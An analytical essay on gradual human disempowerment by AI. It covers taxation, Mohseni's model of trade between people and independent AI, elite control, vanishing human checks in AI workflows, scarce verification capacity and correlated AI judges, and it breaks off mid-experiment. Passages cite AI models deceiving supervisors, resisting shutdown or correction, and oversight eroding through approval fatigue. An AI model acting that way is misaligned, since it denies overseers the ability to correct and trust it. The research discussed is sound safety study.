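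AI revenue also differs from oil revenue. According to a Belfer Center essay, income counts as a rent if it comes from outside the country, takes little work to generate, and goes mainly to the government. AI revenue would meet the first condition only in countries that sold AI services abroad, and the second if AI no longer needed many workers. It doesn't meet the third, because the money goes to companies before any government can tax it. Oil is easier to tax than almost anything else, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the large investment it requires favours state ownership. But an AI company can move its profits to a low-tax country, as Irwin and colleagues point out.

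*Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik, 2017) argues for a wider definition of rents that includes foreign aid, remittances and income that governments create by manipulating the economy. Under that definition, a government could be a rentier state without owning anything if it protected a few AI companies from competition and shared in their profits.

A government that failed to tax AI would have a different problem. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

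(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, but only 9.5 percent when capital receives 90 percent. Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax the use of AI models, and that they pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would replace the lost money, but it would not restore governments' old reason to listen to workers, because the state's budget would depend on the continued use of AI.

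Norway is the obvious counterexample. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it still is one. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund and continues to tax its citizens heavily. This is good evidence that revenue alone doesn't destroy a democracy if good institutions exist before the money arrives, and many countries that are adopting AI are already democracies. But Norway still needed its people, who went on running its hospitals, companies, police and army while oil replaced some of the taxes they would have paid. Even the least democratic oil states need human soldiers and police, whose loyalty they have to keep. Norway is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a state that could do without its citizens' labour altogether.

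### A theorem about trade

Mohseni's November 2026 paper examines the general case in which one side stops needing the other. It tests the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because both gain from cooperating, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Mohseni counts the relationship as mutualism only if people end up better off than before AI and the AI ends up better off than it would be without people.

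In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share *x* and the AI uses the rest to pursue its own goal. If people cooperate, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − *x*. If it keeps everything and works without them, its output is proportional to θ, which measures its independence and runs from 0 to 1. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore agree to give them *x* only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ. People gain only if *x* is greater than the share that makes them as well off as before AI, which Mohseni writes as x_h. A deal that benefits both sides exists if and only if

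θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where x̄ is the share people need in order to keep working and maintain their institutions.

Mohseni calculates people's payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive AI makes those resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. Suppose AI makes their resources five times as productive, and people can keep working with less than a tenth of the total. They would still need 20 percent of the resources to be as well off as before.

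| Output the AI could produce alone | Limit on what it would give people | People's payoff at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.92 |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 0.63 |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 0.39 |
| 100 percent | nothing | 0 |

Once the AI can produce more than 80 percent of its output alone, no trade can leave both sides better off than they would be alone. If AI made people's resources twenty times as productive, people would need only 5 percent of the total, and trade could work until the AI was 95 percent independent. At full independence, trade fails however productive people become, because everything they receive is a loss to the AI. The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, so a very powerful AI that still needs people can be a good trading partner.

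This also limits how much comparative advantage helps people. Mohseni grants that people with a comparative advantage add something to the AI's output, so θ is less than 1. But what they add has to be worth more than the share they need. Even then, the AI may get most of the gain if it has more bargaining power.

People also have leverage from the damage they could do to the AI's output if they refused to cooperate. In the example, an AI that needed nobody would still leave people as well off as before if they could destroy more than 20 percent of its output. Mohseni doesn't call this mutualism, because the AI would do better without people. Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, the share of its output that people can damage shrinks.

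The result assumes that AI becomes independent as it becomes more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that the model does not derive this. The case for it comes partly from Restrepo and from Korinek and Suh, and partly from the prospect of robots that could build and maintain computers without human help. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do, θ may never reach 1 and trade can keep benefiting both sides. If θ does reach 1, the failure of trade follows almost at once. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing what to measure, which is how much of AI's supply of labour, chips and power still requires people.

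An independent AI could still treat people well if it cared about them. Mohseni calculates the minimum weight it would have to give their payoff relative to its own goal. In the example, this minimum is 0.24 for an AI that produces 1 unit of its goal from all the resources, and 0.97 for one that produces 100. These numbers depend on the units and assume that the AI's use for resources grows much faster than people's. If people's resources also became a hundred times as productive, the minimum would stay at 0.24.

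The theorem is about whether people are better off than before AI, not whether they are in control. Mohseni adds a separate result for people who also value being able to correct the AI. The more likely they are to use that ability, the more the AI has to care about them to accept it. An AI with modest goals might therefore give up little to keep people fed and still resist correction.

### Control by a few

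If AI is only a tool, Mohseni's second party is the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. People outside that group would be in the same position as the people in the table. The same could happen if AI still needed human workers, but only a few of them.

Suppose 10,000 engineers keep running AI systems that produce $10 trillion a year. If they all stopped work, they could cause as much disruption as a general strike does today. But a government could buy their loyalty by paying them $10 million each, a total of 1 percent of a year's output. Paying 100 million workers the same amount would cost 100 times a year's output. Governments that depend on millions of people have to offer them things most of them can share, such as schools, decent wages or the vote. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became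 more responsive because they needed so many people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

A small group of workers can sometimes act for everyone. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut off much of the state's income, and the shah left the country in January 1979. They were a small part of the workforce, but they struck during mass protests and shared many of the protesters' demands. If ten thousand very well-paid engineers did the work that remained, they might have more in common with the owners of the AI systems than with the people who had lost their jobs.

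They would also have to stay united. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A group has leverage if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls the supply of computing. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite, the elite remains better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. The rest of the population needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. People could therefore be well off on average while most were worse off than before.

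Humans would still be in control under such an elite, as in Amodei's drone-army scenario, but what happened to everyone else would depend on how the elite chose to treat them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens people's loss of influence, but Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it, since people interpret what is happening, form movements and fight back. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social upheaval, the "social singularity", that redirects the technology before it arrives. There are small signs of people reacting in advance, such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which brought gradual disempowerment to a general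 audience in October 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against handing over too much. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. So they disagree with Jedlička mainly about how strong the resistance would be, rather than whether there would be any.

Jedlička's historical examples support both sides. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived. Hollywood writers, who were highly skilled and organised, used a strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI, and studios still needed their scripts. Workers whom nobody needs cannot strike, and protest may also become harder if the police and army rely on AI. Kulveit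 and colleagues suggest that a state with such forces could detect and stop unrest before it put pressure on the government.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, so people are unlikely to lose influence in the same way everywhere. This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back may fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the places where people have the least say. Divergence therefore helps only if the more careful countries can protect themselves from the others.

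The critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence look improbable while people are still needed. It gives less reason to doubt that people would eventually lose their influence. Jedlička accepts that the decline could be gradual for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. The paper lists ways society might change course but doesn't specify when any of them would be strong enough.

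### Votes without work

A simpler reply is that people would still have votes and could use them to regulate AI. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their support, so people can have political influence without being useful to the economy.

But retired people live in countries that need younger workers, taxpayers and soldiers, many of whom have parents on a pension and expect to draw one themselves. Every democracy so far has needed at least one of these groups. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Voters would keep their formal authority, but much of the real authority would pass to those systems. A government that no longer needed its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights.

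Laws can at least ensure that some person answers for what an AI system does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. The company could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the owners and hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. It is often hard to tell which of many AI agents did something, and for whom, and A-corps would solve that problem. But AI systems would still make the daily decisions. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could pass limited permissions to other AI systems without asking the owners.

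Mohseni responds to the legal argument by arguing that someone has to enforce the law. If an AI does it, people depend on that AI's goodwill. If designers build obedience to the law into every AI, they have to solve the alignment problem first. A country could also reserve enforcement for human judges and inspectors, but everyone else would then depend on a small group of officials and would need a way to remove them.

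## Where the remaining human steps sit in the workflow

The positions described so far disagree partly about which work people will keep. If people keep the steps that set the direction of the work, a small share may be enough for control. But a firm that adopts AI to cut costs looks for the cheapest arrangement, which may leave people at other steps.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat a job as an ordered series of steps and assume that the firm has to complete every step to produce anything, whereas most models of automation treat a job as a collection of separate tasks. Each step can be manual, augmented or automated. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output to its own next step without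 a person checking it.

In one example, a data scientist's work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, analysing it, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist does the first and last steps without AI. AI does the three in between, and the data scientist checks only the draft report. Drafting is therefore augmented, while finding and analysing the data are automated. Together these three steps form an AI chain, a run of consecutive steps done by AI in which a person checks only the last output.

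### Why a chain can absorb a step that people do better

Demirer and colleagues show that assigning each step to a human or AI by comparative advantage can be wrong when AI does the neighbouring steps, because a single check covers the whole chain.

Suppose the data scientist produces a short routine report. Checking an output takes 6 minutes, including the time to give the AI its instructions, and if the output is wrong the AI tries again until it succeeds. It succeeds in 95 percent of attempts at finding the data, 85 percent at the analysis and 95 percent at drafting. By hand, the analysis takes 5 minutes and the other two steps take 10 minutes each. In the model, the expected human time for a chain is

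time to check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. As in O-ring production, the chances multiply.

With AI, the analysis alone takes 7.1 minutes (6/0.85), so it is quicker by hand. Finding the data takes 6.3 minutes (6/0.95), as does drafting the report, so AI should do both. But the full chain takes AI only 7.8 minutes (6/(0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95)).

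| Arrangement | Expected human time | Points of human contact |
|---|---|---|
| The person does everything | 25 minutes | 3 |
| AI does everything, the person checks each step | 19.7 minutes | 3 |
| AI finds the data and drafts, the person does the analysis | 17.6 minutes | 3 |
| AI does everything, the person checks the analysis and the report | 13.7 minutes | 2 |
| AI does everything, the person checks only the report | 7.8 minutes | 1 |

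If the data scientist does the analysis, they break the chain and have to check the data before using it. Even if they could do the analysis instantly, this arrangement would take 12.6 minutes. The firm would prefer the full chain unless the AI's success rate at the analysis fell below about 38 percent.

Demirer and colleagues prove that however large a person's advantage at a step, some possible set of neighbouring steps would make it cheaper to give the step to AI. They also prove that making AI more reliable at the step or its neighbours never moves the step back to the person. Both results hold the rest of the workflow fixed. In their example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 percent of the time, but the firm still includes that step in an AI chain because this takes 15.6 units of time instead of 35.4. The chain saves time because the preceding step no longer has to be done by hand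 or checked separately, either of which would take 25 units.

The model assumes that a check takes the same time however many steps it covers. The example doesn't depend much on this, since the chain would beat the arrangement with a person in the middle even if checking the report took 13 minutes. The model also makes a much stronger assumption, that the final check catches every failure.

Human steps can disappear suddenly as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy, and rate the AI's general quality from 0 to 1. When quality is between 0.5 and about 0.92, a person does the hard step and checks the AI's work on the easy one. Above 0.92, the firm has the AI do both steps in a row, although it still fails at the hard one more than half the time.

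The order of the steps also affects how much of the work humans do. In another of their examples, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the steps it does well alternate with the steps it does badly, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2. Reordering the same steps, with the same AI, lowers the human task share from 100 percent to 50 percent.

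### Evidence that AI steps cluster

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people used it for that step, and where the step came in the workflow. They started with O*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human annotators had already judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. The researchers measured actual use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. By these measures, AI could help with 44 percent of the tasks, and people were using it for 13 percent.

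O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked the language model GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used the Process Classification Framework of the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), in which practitioners list the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order they perform them. The framework has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. APQC has no data on AI use, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15 percent of the steps had such a match, and the researchers counted the rest as not using AI.

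| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in longer runs than chance would produce | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in 1,000 random reorderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in random reorderings |
| People are more likely to use AI for a step if they use it for the step next to it | 10 to 13 percentage points more likely; 4 to 6 points when comparing similar occupations or activities | Too few comparable steps to test |
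| Scattering the steps that AI could do reduces its use | No clear effect | AI use lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scattering |

Long chains were still rare in these data, since most runs were a single step. In comparisons between similar occupations or activities, AI use two steps away made no clear difference, as one would expect if chains are short.

The O*NET results depend on whether GPT-5-mini put the tasks in a realistic order. Ten other prompts gave similar results. When the researchers shuffled the steps in APQC processes and asked the model to restore the order, it got 70 percent of adjacent pairs right, against 50 percent by chance. It did about as well on records of more than 200,000 real cases, including traffic fines, hospital treatment and loan applications.

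The researchers also dropped tasks that workers rarely perform. In 11 of 12 samples, runs were still longer than in the average random reordering, but they were clearly longer in only four. The effect of neighbouring steps stayed positive in 65 of 66 estimates. The APQC result on scattering kept its sign under all 11 matching standards, though its size ranged from 0.11 to 0.63 standard deviations.

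Demirer and colleagues present these results as associations, not causal effects. AI steps might cluster because neighbouring steps resemble each other. More importantly, the data don't record whether a person read the output of each step. A Claude user may have read every answer before asking the next question. The tests support the claim that AI use clusters, but they are only indirect evidence that firms remove human checks between AI steps.

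Workflow designs give more direct evidence about human checks. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform that connects AI models to email, databases and other services, and found that steps requiring human approval were relatively uncommon. One template sorts incoming email by type and saves a draft reply suited to that type. If the AI mistakes a complaint for a billing question, the user may not notice until they read an odd draft. The templates are designs people chose to share, so they are weak evidence about what large companies run.

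### How checkpoints disappear

In the routine report example, the data scientist used to check the data, do the analysis and check the report. After the change, they see only the report. Demirer and colleagues write that an automated step runs "entirely beneath their awareness". The firm made this change by comparing 17.6 minutes with 7.8, without deciding that the analysis no longer needed human judgement. The data scientist has as much formal authority over the report as before but less real authority, because they know less about how it was produced.

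The checkpoint may be hard to restore later. In the long-run version of the model, the firm also redesigns jobs and pays workers according to the skills each job requires. A chain requires only the skill to check its last output, so the firm can save money by hiring somebody who can judge a report but has never learned to do the analysis. If the firm later wanted a person to review the analysis, it would first have to find or train someone who could.

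*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the work of checking moves to before and after the agent acts. People have to decide beforehand what an agent may do and which actions need confirmation, and afterwards they have to validate the result and repair any damage. They can keep some control this way, especially if they set tight limits in advance. But the paper warns that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred.

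### What people control from the two ends

Handing the middle steps to AI might not reduce human control much. In the original example, the data scientist still chooses the question and decides whether the report is good enough to present, and these steps seem closest to setting the direction. In *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, an earlier draft of the same research, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) expect that with very capable AI the human role "shrinks to asking and judging". They mention the music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for his confidence in his own taste.

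Research on automated checking gives some support to this view. *Sherlock* (2025) considers where to put checks in a workflow when there is money for only a few. Its method covers the final steps first, because they determine the result directly, and then the initial steps, because early errors spread. Steps in between come last, with priority for those that combine many inputs. The method aims for correct output on test problems, which is a narrower goal than keeping humans in control.

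In the chaining model, the data scientist chooses the question only because AI is not yet worth using for that step. If AI became reliable at proposing questions, that step could become part of the chain too, and the data scientist might only ask for something useful about the firm's customers. A person would still be at the end of every chain, but only because the model defines a chain that way.

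Rubin can also judge a finished song by listening to it. A finished report doesn't necessarily contain everything its reader needs to judge it.

### When the middle decides the result

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked each to test the same six hypotheses. The middle half of the agents' estimates of how fast trading volume changed spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 percent of the variation. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

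Both measures are defensible, so a manager could ask a sensible question, receive a competent report and approve it without realising that the other measure would have given a different answer. In the routine report example, the choice of measure would fall in the analysis, which the data scientist no longer sees. A person who made only that choice would have determined most of the result. For some of the other hypotheses, no single choice explained much of the variation, so there would have been no obvious place for a checkpoint.

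Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tracked how such differences develop. They gave AI agents the same data but opposing beliefs about disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report. After one round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew over the following rounds and widened again when they chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72 percent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

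An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86 percent of the reports. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human experts passed 31. The reviewers saw about as much detail as readers of a published study usually do. Someone who set the question and had experts review the finished report could therefore have accepted either answer.

This experiment also shows that people can have a lot of influence at the start. The agents got their beliefs from a short paragraph in their instructions, so whoever wrote it influenced the conclusion without taking part in the analysis. The reader of the report had much less influence. Controlling the work from its start and end is therefore more plausible for someone who writes the full instructions than for someone who only supplies a question and approves the answer.

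Detailed instructions do not remove the problem, however. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified exactly which quantity the agents should estimate. The agents still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of an effect, because they prepared the data differently or controlled for different variables. Changing the model also shifted the results. Gao and Xiao likewise found that different models consistently preferred different measures. A firm that always used the same model might get consistent answers and never discover that they depended on a choice the model had made.

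*meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage AI system for reviewing medical and other research. If the system wrongly rejects a study early on, no later stage will include it, and readers of the finished review can't tell that it is missing. A person must therefore approve the work at five points before it continues. According to the paper, though, these approvals are better seen as a way to build trust than as a proven improvement in quality, since full automation may outperform people at some of the tasks.

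A human check at the end is enough if bad choices along the way show in the result. For example, if the analysis fails because of a wrong date format, the report will probably look absurd and the data scientist will send it back. But when several defensible choices lead to different, equally plausible reports, a person has to see the choice itself to control the outcome.

### Putting some checks back

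Some checks in the middle of the workflow don't need a person. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a series of AI agents that produced reports on 140 questions. With no checks, 61 percent of the false claims that agents introduced survived to the end. With an automatic check of the numbers, 58 percent survived when the check ran only at the end, and 16 percent when it ran after every hand-off. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the end check could detect errors but, unlike the data scientist, could not send the work back. A program that checks numbers also does not check whether volume should be measured in dollars.

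An agent could instead ask a person about the choices that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent reviews its plan for ambiguities before carrying it out. If it finds an unresolved choice with important consequences, it asks before doing any work that depends on the answer. In the routine report example, checking the analysis every time adds 5.9 minutes to each report. If the agent stopped for a similar check in one report out of ten, it would add an average of about 0.6 minutes per report.

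The agent would then have to recognise which choices are important. Gao and Xiao propose a way to identify them. One AI agent lists the defensible choices in a study, another rejects the invalid ones, and a third runs the remaining combinations. For ten published studies, the method took hours and cost tens of dollars per study. The choices most likely to overturn a conclusion were largely absent from the published text. A manager could use such a list to make the important choices without doing the analysis, although the AI would still influence what was on the list.

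### Costs to outsiders and legal requirements

As with the close review described earlier, a firm will pay for a check in the middle of the workflow only if it expects to save more than the check costs. At a wage of $60 an hour, the extra 5.9 minutes spent checking the analysis cost $5.90 a report. Suppose this check prevents an average of $10 of damage per report that the final check would miss. The firm will keep the check if it would bear all of that damage itself, but will drop it if $8 would fall on customers, because the check would then save the firm only $2.

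*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) studies hiring systems in which AI rewrites text and may invent a credential, which a real interview can then be based on. The best set of instructions still allowed inventions in half of the outputs. A human check without such instructions left at least one problem in three quarters of outputs, so the paper recommends using both. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that humans focus on, among other things, actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the work.

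If the law required a person to check the analysis, the firm's fastest permitted arrangement would take 13.7 minutes. The AI would still do the analysis, because giving it back to the data scientist would take 17.6 minutes. If the law required only that a person review the work, the 7.8-minute chain the firm already uses would comply. A rule meant to preserve control over the analysis would therefore have to specify the analysis step.

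Better AI would not much reduce the time this rule adds. With an AI that never failed, the chain would take 6 minutes of human time and the required check would add another 6. The check would also prevent fewer errors, so firms would have a stronger case for abolishing it. That case would be weaker if the check was meant to let a person choose between defensible analyses, since an AI that made no errors would still have to choose one.

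## Whether a few people can check the work of many agents

A law that requires a person to check an AI system's analysis works only if somebody has time to check it. Suppose an engineer needs 12 minutes to review one software change. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the engineer can review 40. If the company produces 50 changes a day, the engineer can review 80 percent of them. If it adds AI agents and produces 400, the same engineer can review only 10 percent. The table uses an assumed defect rate of one change in twenty.

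| Changes in a day | Share the engineer reviews | Defective changes nobody reviews | Time per change if the engineer looks at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 percent | 0.5 | 9.6 minutes |
| 100 | 40 percent | 3 | 4.8 minutes |
| 400 | 10 percent | 18 | 1.2 minutes |

The company could hire nine more reviewers, leave most changes unread, or have the engineer spend only 72 seconds on each one. In the last two cases, the engineer can still reject any change but has lost real authority over most of them.

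### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu build a model of the economy around this shortage of checking time in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026). They point out that a manager who can judge one agent's work well may not have enough hours to judge the work of a hundred.

Each task in the model has two costs. In the simplest version, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available compute, so it falls as compute grows. The cost to verify it, by having a person check the result, is

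checker's wage × time until the outcome is known / checker's experience

Checking a piece of work can take anywhere from milliseconds, for a program that won't compile, to years, for an investment in a start-up. Experience shortens the check because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting to see. But experts also charge more. If one expert needs half as long as another and charges two and a half times as much per hour, the check costs 25 percent more.

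Firms give a task to AI when the AI costs less than a human's wage. They can afford to check the result when checking costs less than their verification budget, which is the most they are willing to spend on it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The example below uses invented numbers for an economy with 100 tasks.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks at first | After compute grows | After checkers also lose experience |
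|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30 | 55 | 37 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 10 | 35 | 53 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30 | 5 | 7 |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the example, the gap rises from −20 percentage points to 30 and then 50. It can be a misleading warning sign, since ten tasks are in the runaway risk zone even when the gap is −20.

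Catalini and colleagues prove that, with enough compute, every task becomes cheap to automate, and that the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks people can afford to check. Both results follow almost directly from the cost formulas. The model assumes the important asymmetry, which is that compute lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of having a person check it. The core model also takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of compute as given. In a real economy, a shortage of checkers would raise their pay and draw more people into the work.

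The result also depends on how the model defines human verification. If somebody finds a way to measure whether work is good, such as an automatic test, that test counts as ordinary work that machines can do. Human verification is whatever remains, so by definition people have to do it. The dispute with Restrepo is about how much will remain, and Catalini and colleagues themselves expect the amount to shrink as machines learn to measure more.

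The verification formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow tasks. It includes the checker's wage for the whole wait, on the grounds that the checker is responsible until the outcome is known. But one person can be responsible for many investments at once.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that agents drift away from what people want whenever the gap is positive, unless people spend time correcting them. If people stop, alignment in the model decays exponentially, at a rate that is an unmeasured parameter. The paper cites experiments in which AI models deceived their supervisors or resisted being shut down. These are good evidence that misaligned behaviour occurs, but not that it grows in proportion to unchecked work.

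### Why unchecked work can pay

In the model, the harm from unchecked work is

(1 − alignment) × (1 − share of agents' work that people can verify) × amount of agents' work

A firm weighs the cost of checking against the part of this harm that it has to pay for. If courts, insurers and customers make it pay for very little of the harm, it spends as little on checking as it can. It then keeps the savings from automation while other people bear most of the risk.

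Firms also check too little because some of the benefit goes to their competitors. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $1 million to develop and would save each of ten firms $300,000. The tests are worth $3 million to the industry, but no single firm gains by paying for them. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careful firms may also lose customers to cheaper ones.

Catalini and colleagues propose stricter liability, compulsory insurance and records that let buyers trace how work was done. They also suggest limiting the number of agents according to how much of their work people can verify. Suppose agents are 90 percent aligned, people can verify half of their work, and a regulator tolerates 20 units of harm. The limit would then be 400 units of agents' work. If people could verify three quarters, it would be 800. Under such a limit, a firm would have to improve its checking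 before it could add agents. But the regulator would need a reliable measure of alignment, which is hard to get.

### Stretching human attention

People can have some control over work without reading all of it. The engineer with 400 changes could review a random 40 and send back the whole day's work if any of those has a defect. Assuming the engineer recognises every defect they see, this would stop the batch about 88 percent of the time if 20 of the 400 changes were defective, and about a third of the time if only four were.

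Automatic tests can cover all 400, and for some work they leave people little to check. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Catalini and colleagues contrast such cases with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before anyone had established its long-term side effects. Most office work is in between. For example, a test can confirm that a program gives the right totals, but not that the company needed those totals.

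AI reviewers can choose which lines of a draft to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with 540 AI sessions, in which AI reviewers checked drafts that an AI had written. Reviewers who could look up only one line caught 32 percent of the defective drafts, because they picked the faulty line about twice as often as they would have by chance. With three lookups they caught 48 percent, and with nine they caught all of them.

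How much the reviewers checked depended on the error rate the experimenters gave them. The instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were defective. When 30 percent were defective but the experimenters said 3 percent, reviewers made about seven fewer lookups. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, but the same calculation applies to them. Whoever supplies the error rate influences how much gets checked, and in a firm that may be the agents' vendor.

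The amount of work people must review also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 400 changes a day, the first system would need four full-time reviewers and the second would need three. This saving is useful because 74 percent of the 86 deployed agent systems in another study the paper cites rely mainly on human evaluation. But it is small compared with an eightfold increase in the amount of work.

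Liability gives firms a reason to use experts' limited attention well. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start selling insured results, with experts checking the riskiest work because their employer pays for mistakes. They expect these experts to work where courts and regulators penalize failure heavily, such as in healthcare and finance. Firms would have little reason to hire them where harm is slow or spread over many people. Insurance also pays people after something has gone wrong but doesn't give them a way to stop it.

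### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. If an agent and its reviewer have learned from similar data, the reviewer will often accept the agent's plausible mistakes. The firm then records more work as checked while these mistakes accumulate.

Researchers have measured such shared errors in panels of AI judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

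n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, or 51 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this on fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Using different models as judges reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would, and changing the model family, the instruction style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

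These results support the warning about false confidence, but they give less support to the model's assumption that agents drift much faster when AI checks them than when people do. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than any single judge. Such a panel is harmful mainly if a firm treats it as 21 independent opinions and stops using human reviewers.

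Human reviewers are a weaker benchmark than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68 percent failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training helped only a little. When AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects, they reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people should spend their time on what the work means and whether it answers the right question, and leave much of the technical checking to AI agents.

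In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### What reviewers miss

The engineer in the example catches every defect they look at, but real reviewers miss some. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get for when it fails.

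Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training can push agents to write short, confident summaries that are even easier to approve. Their paper reviews earlier research and takes a position, but it doesn't test the loop.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

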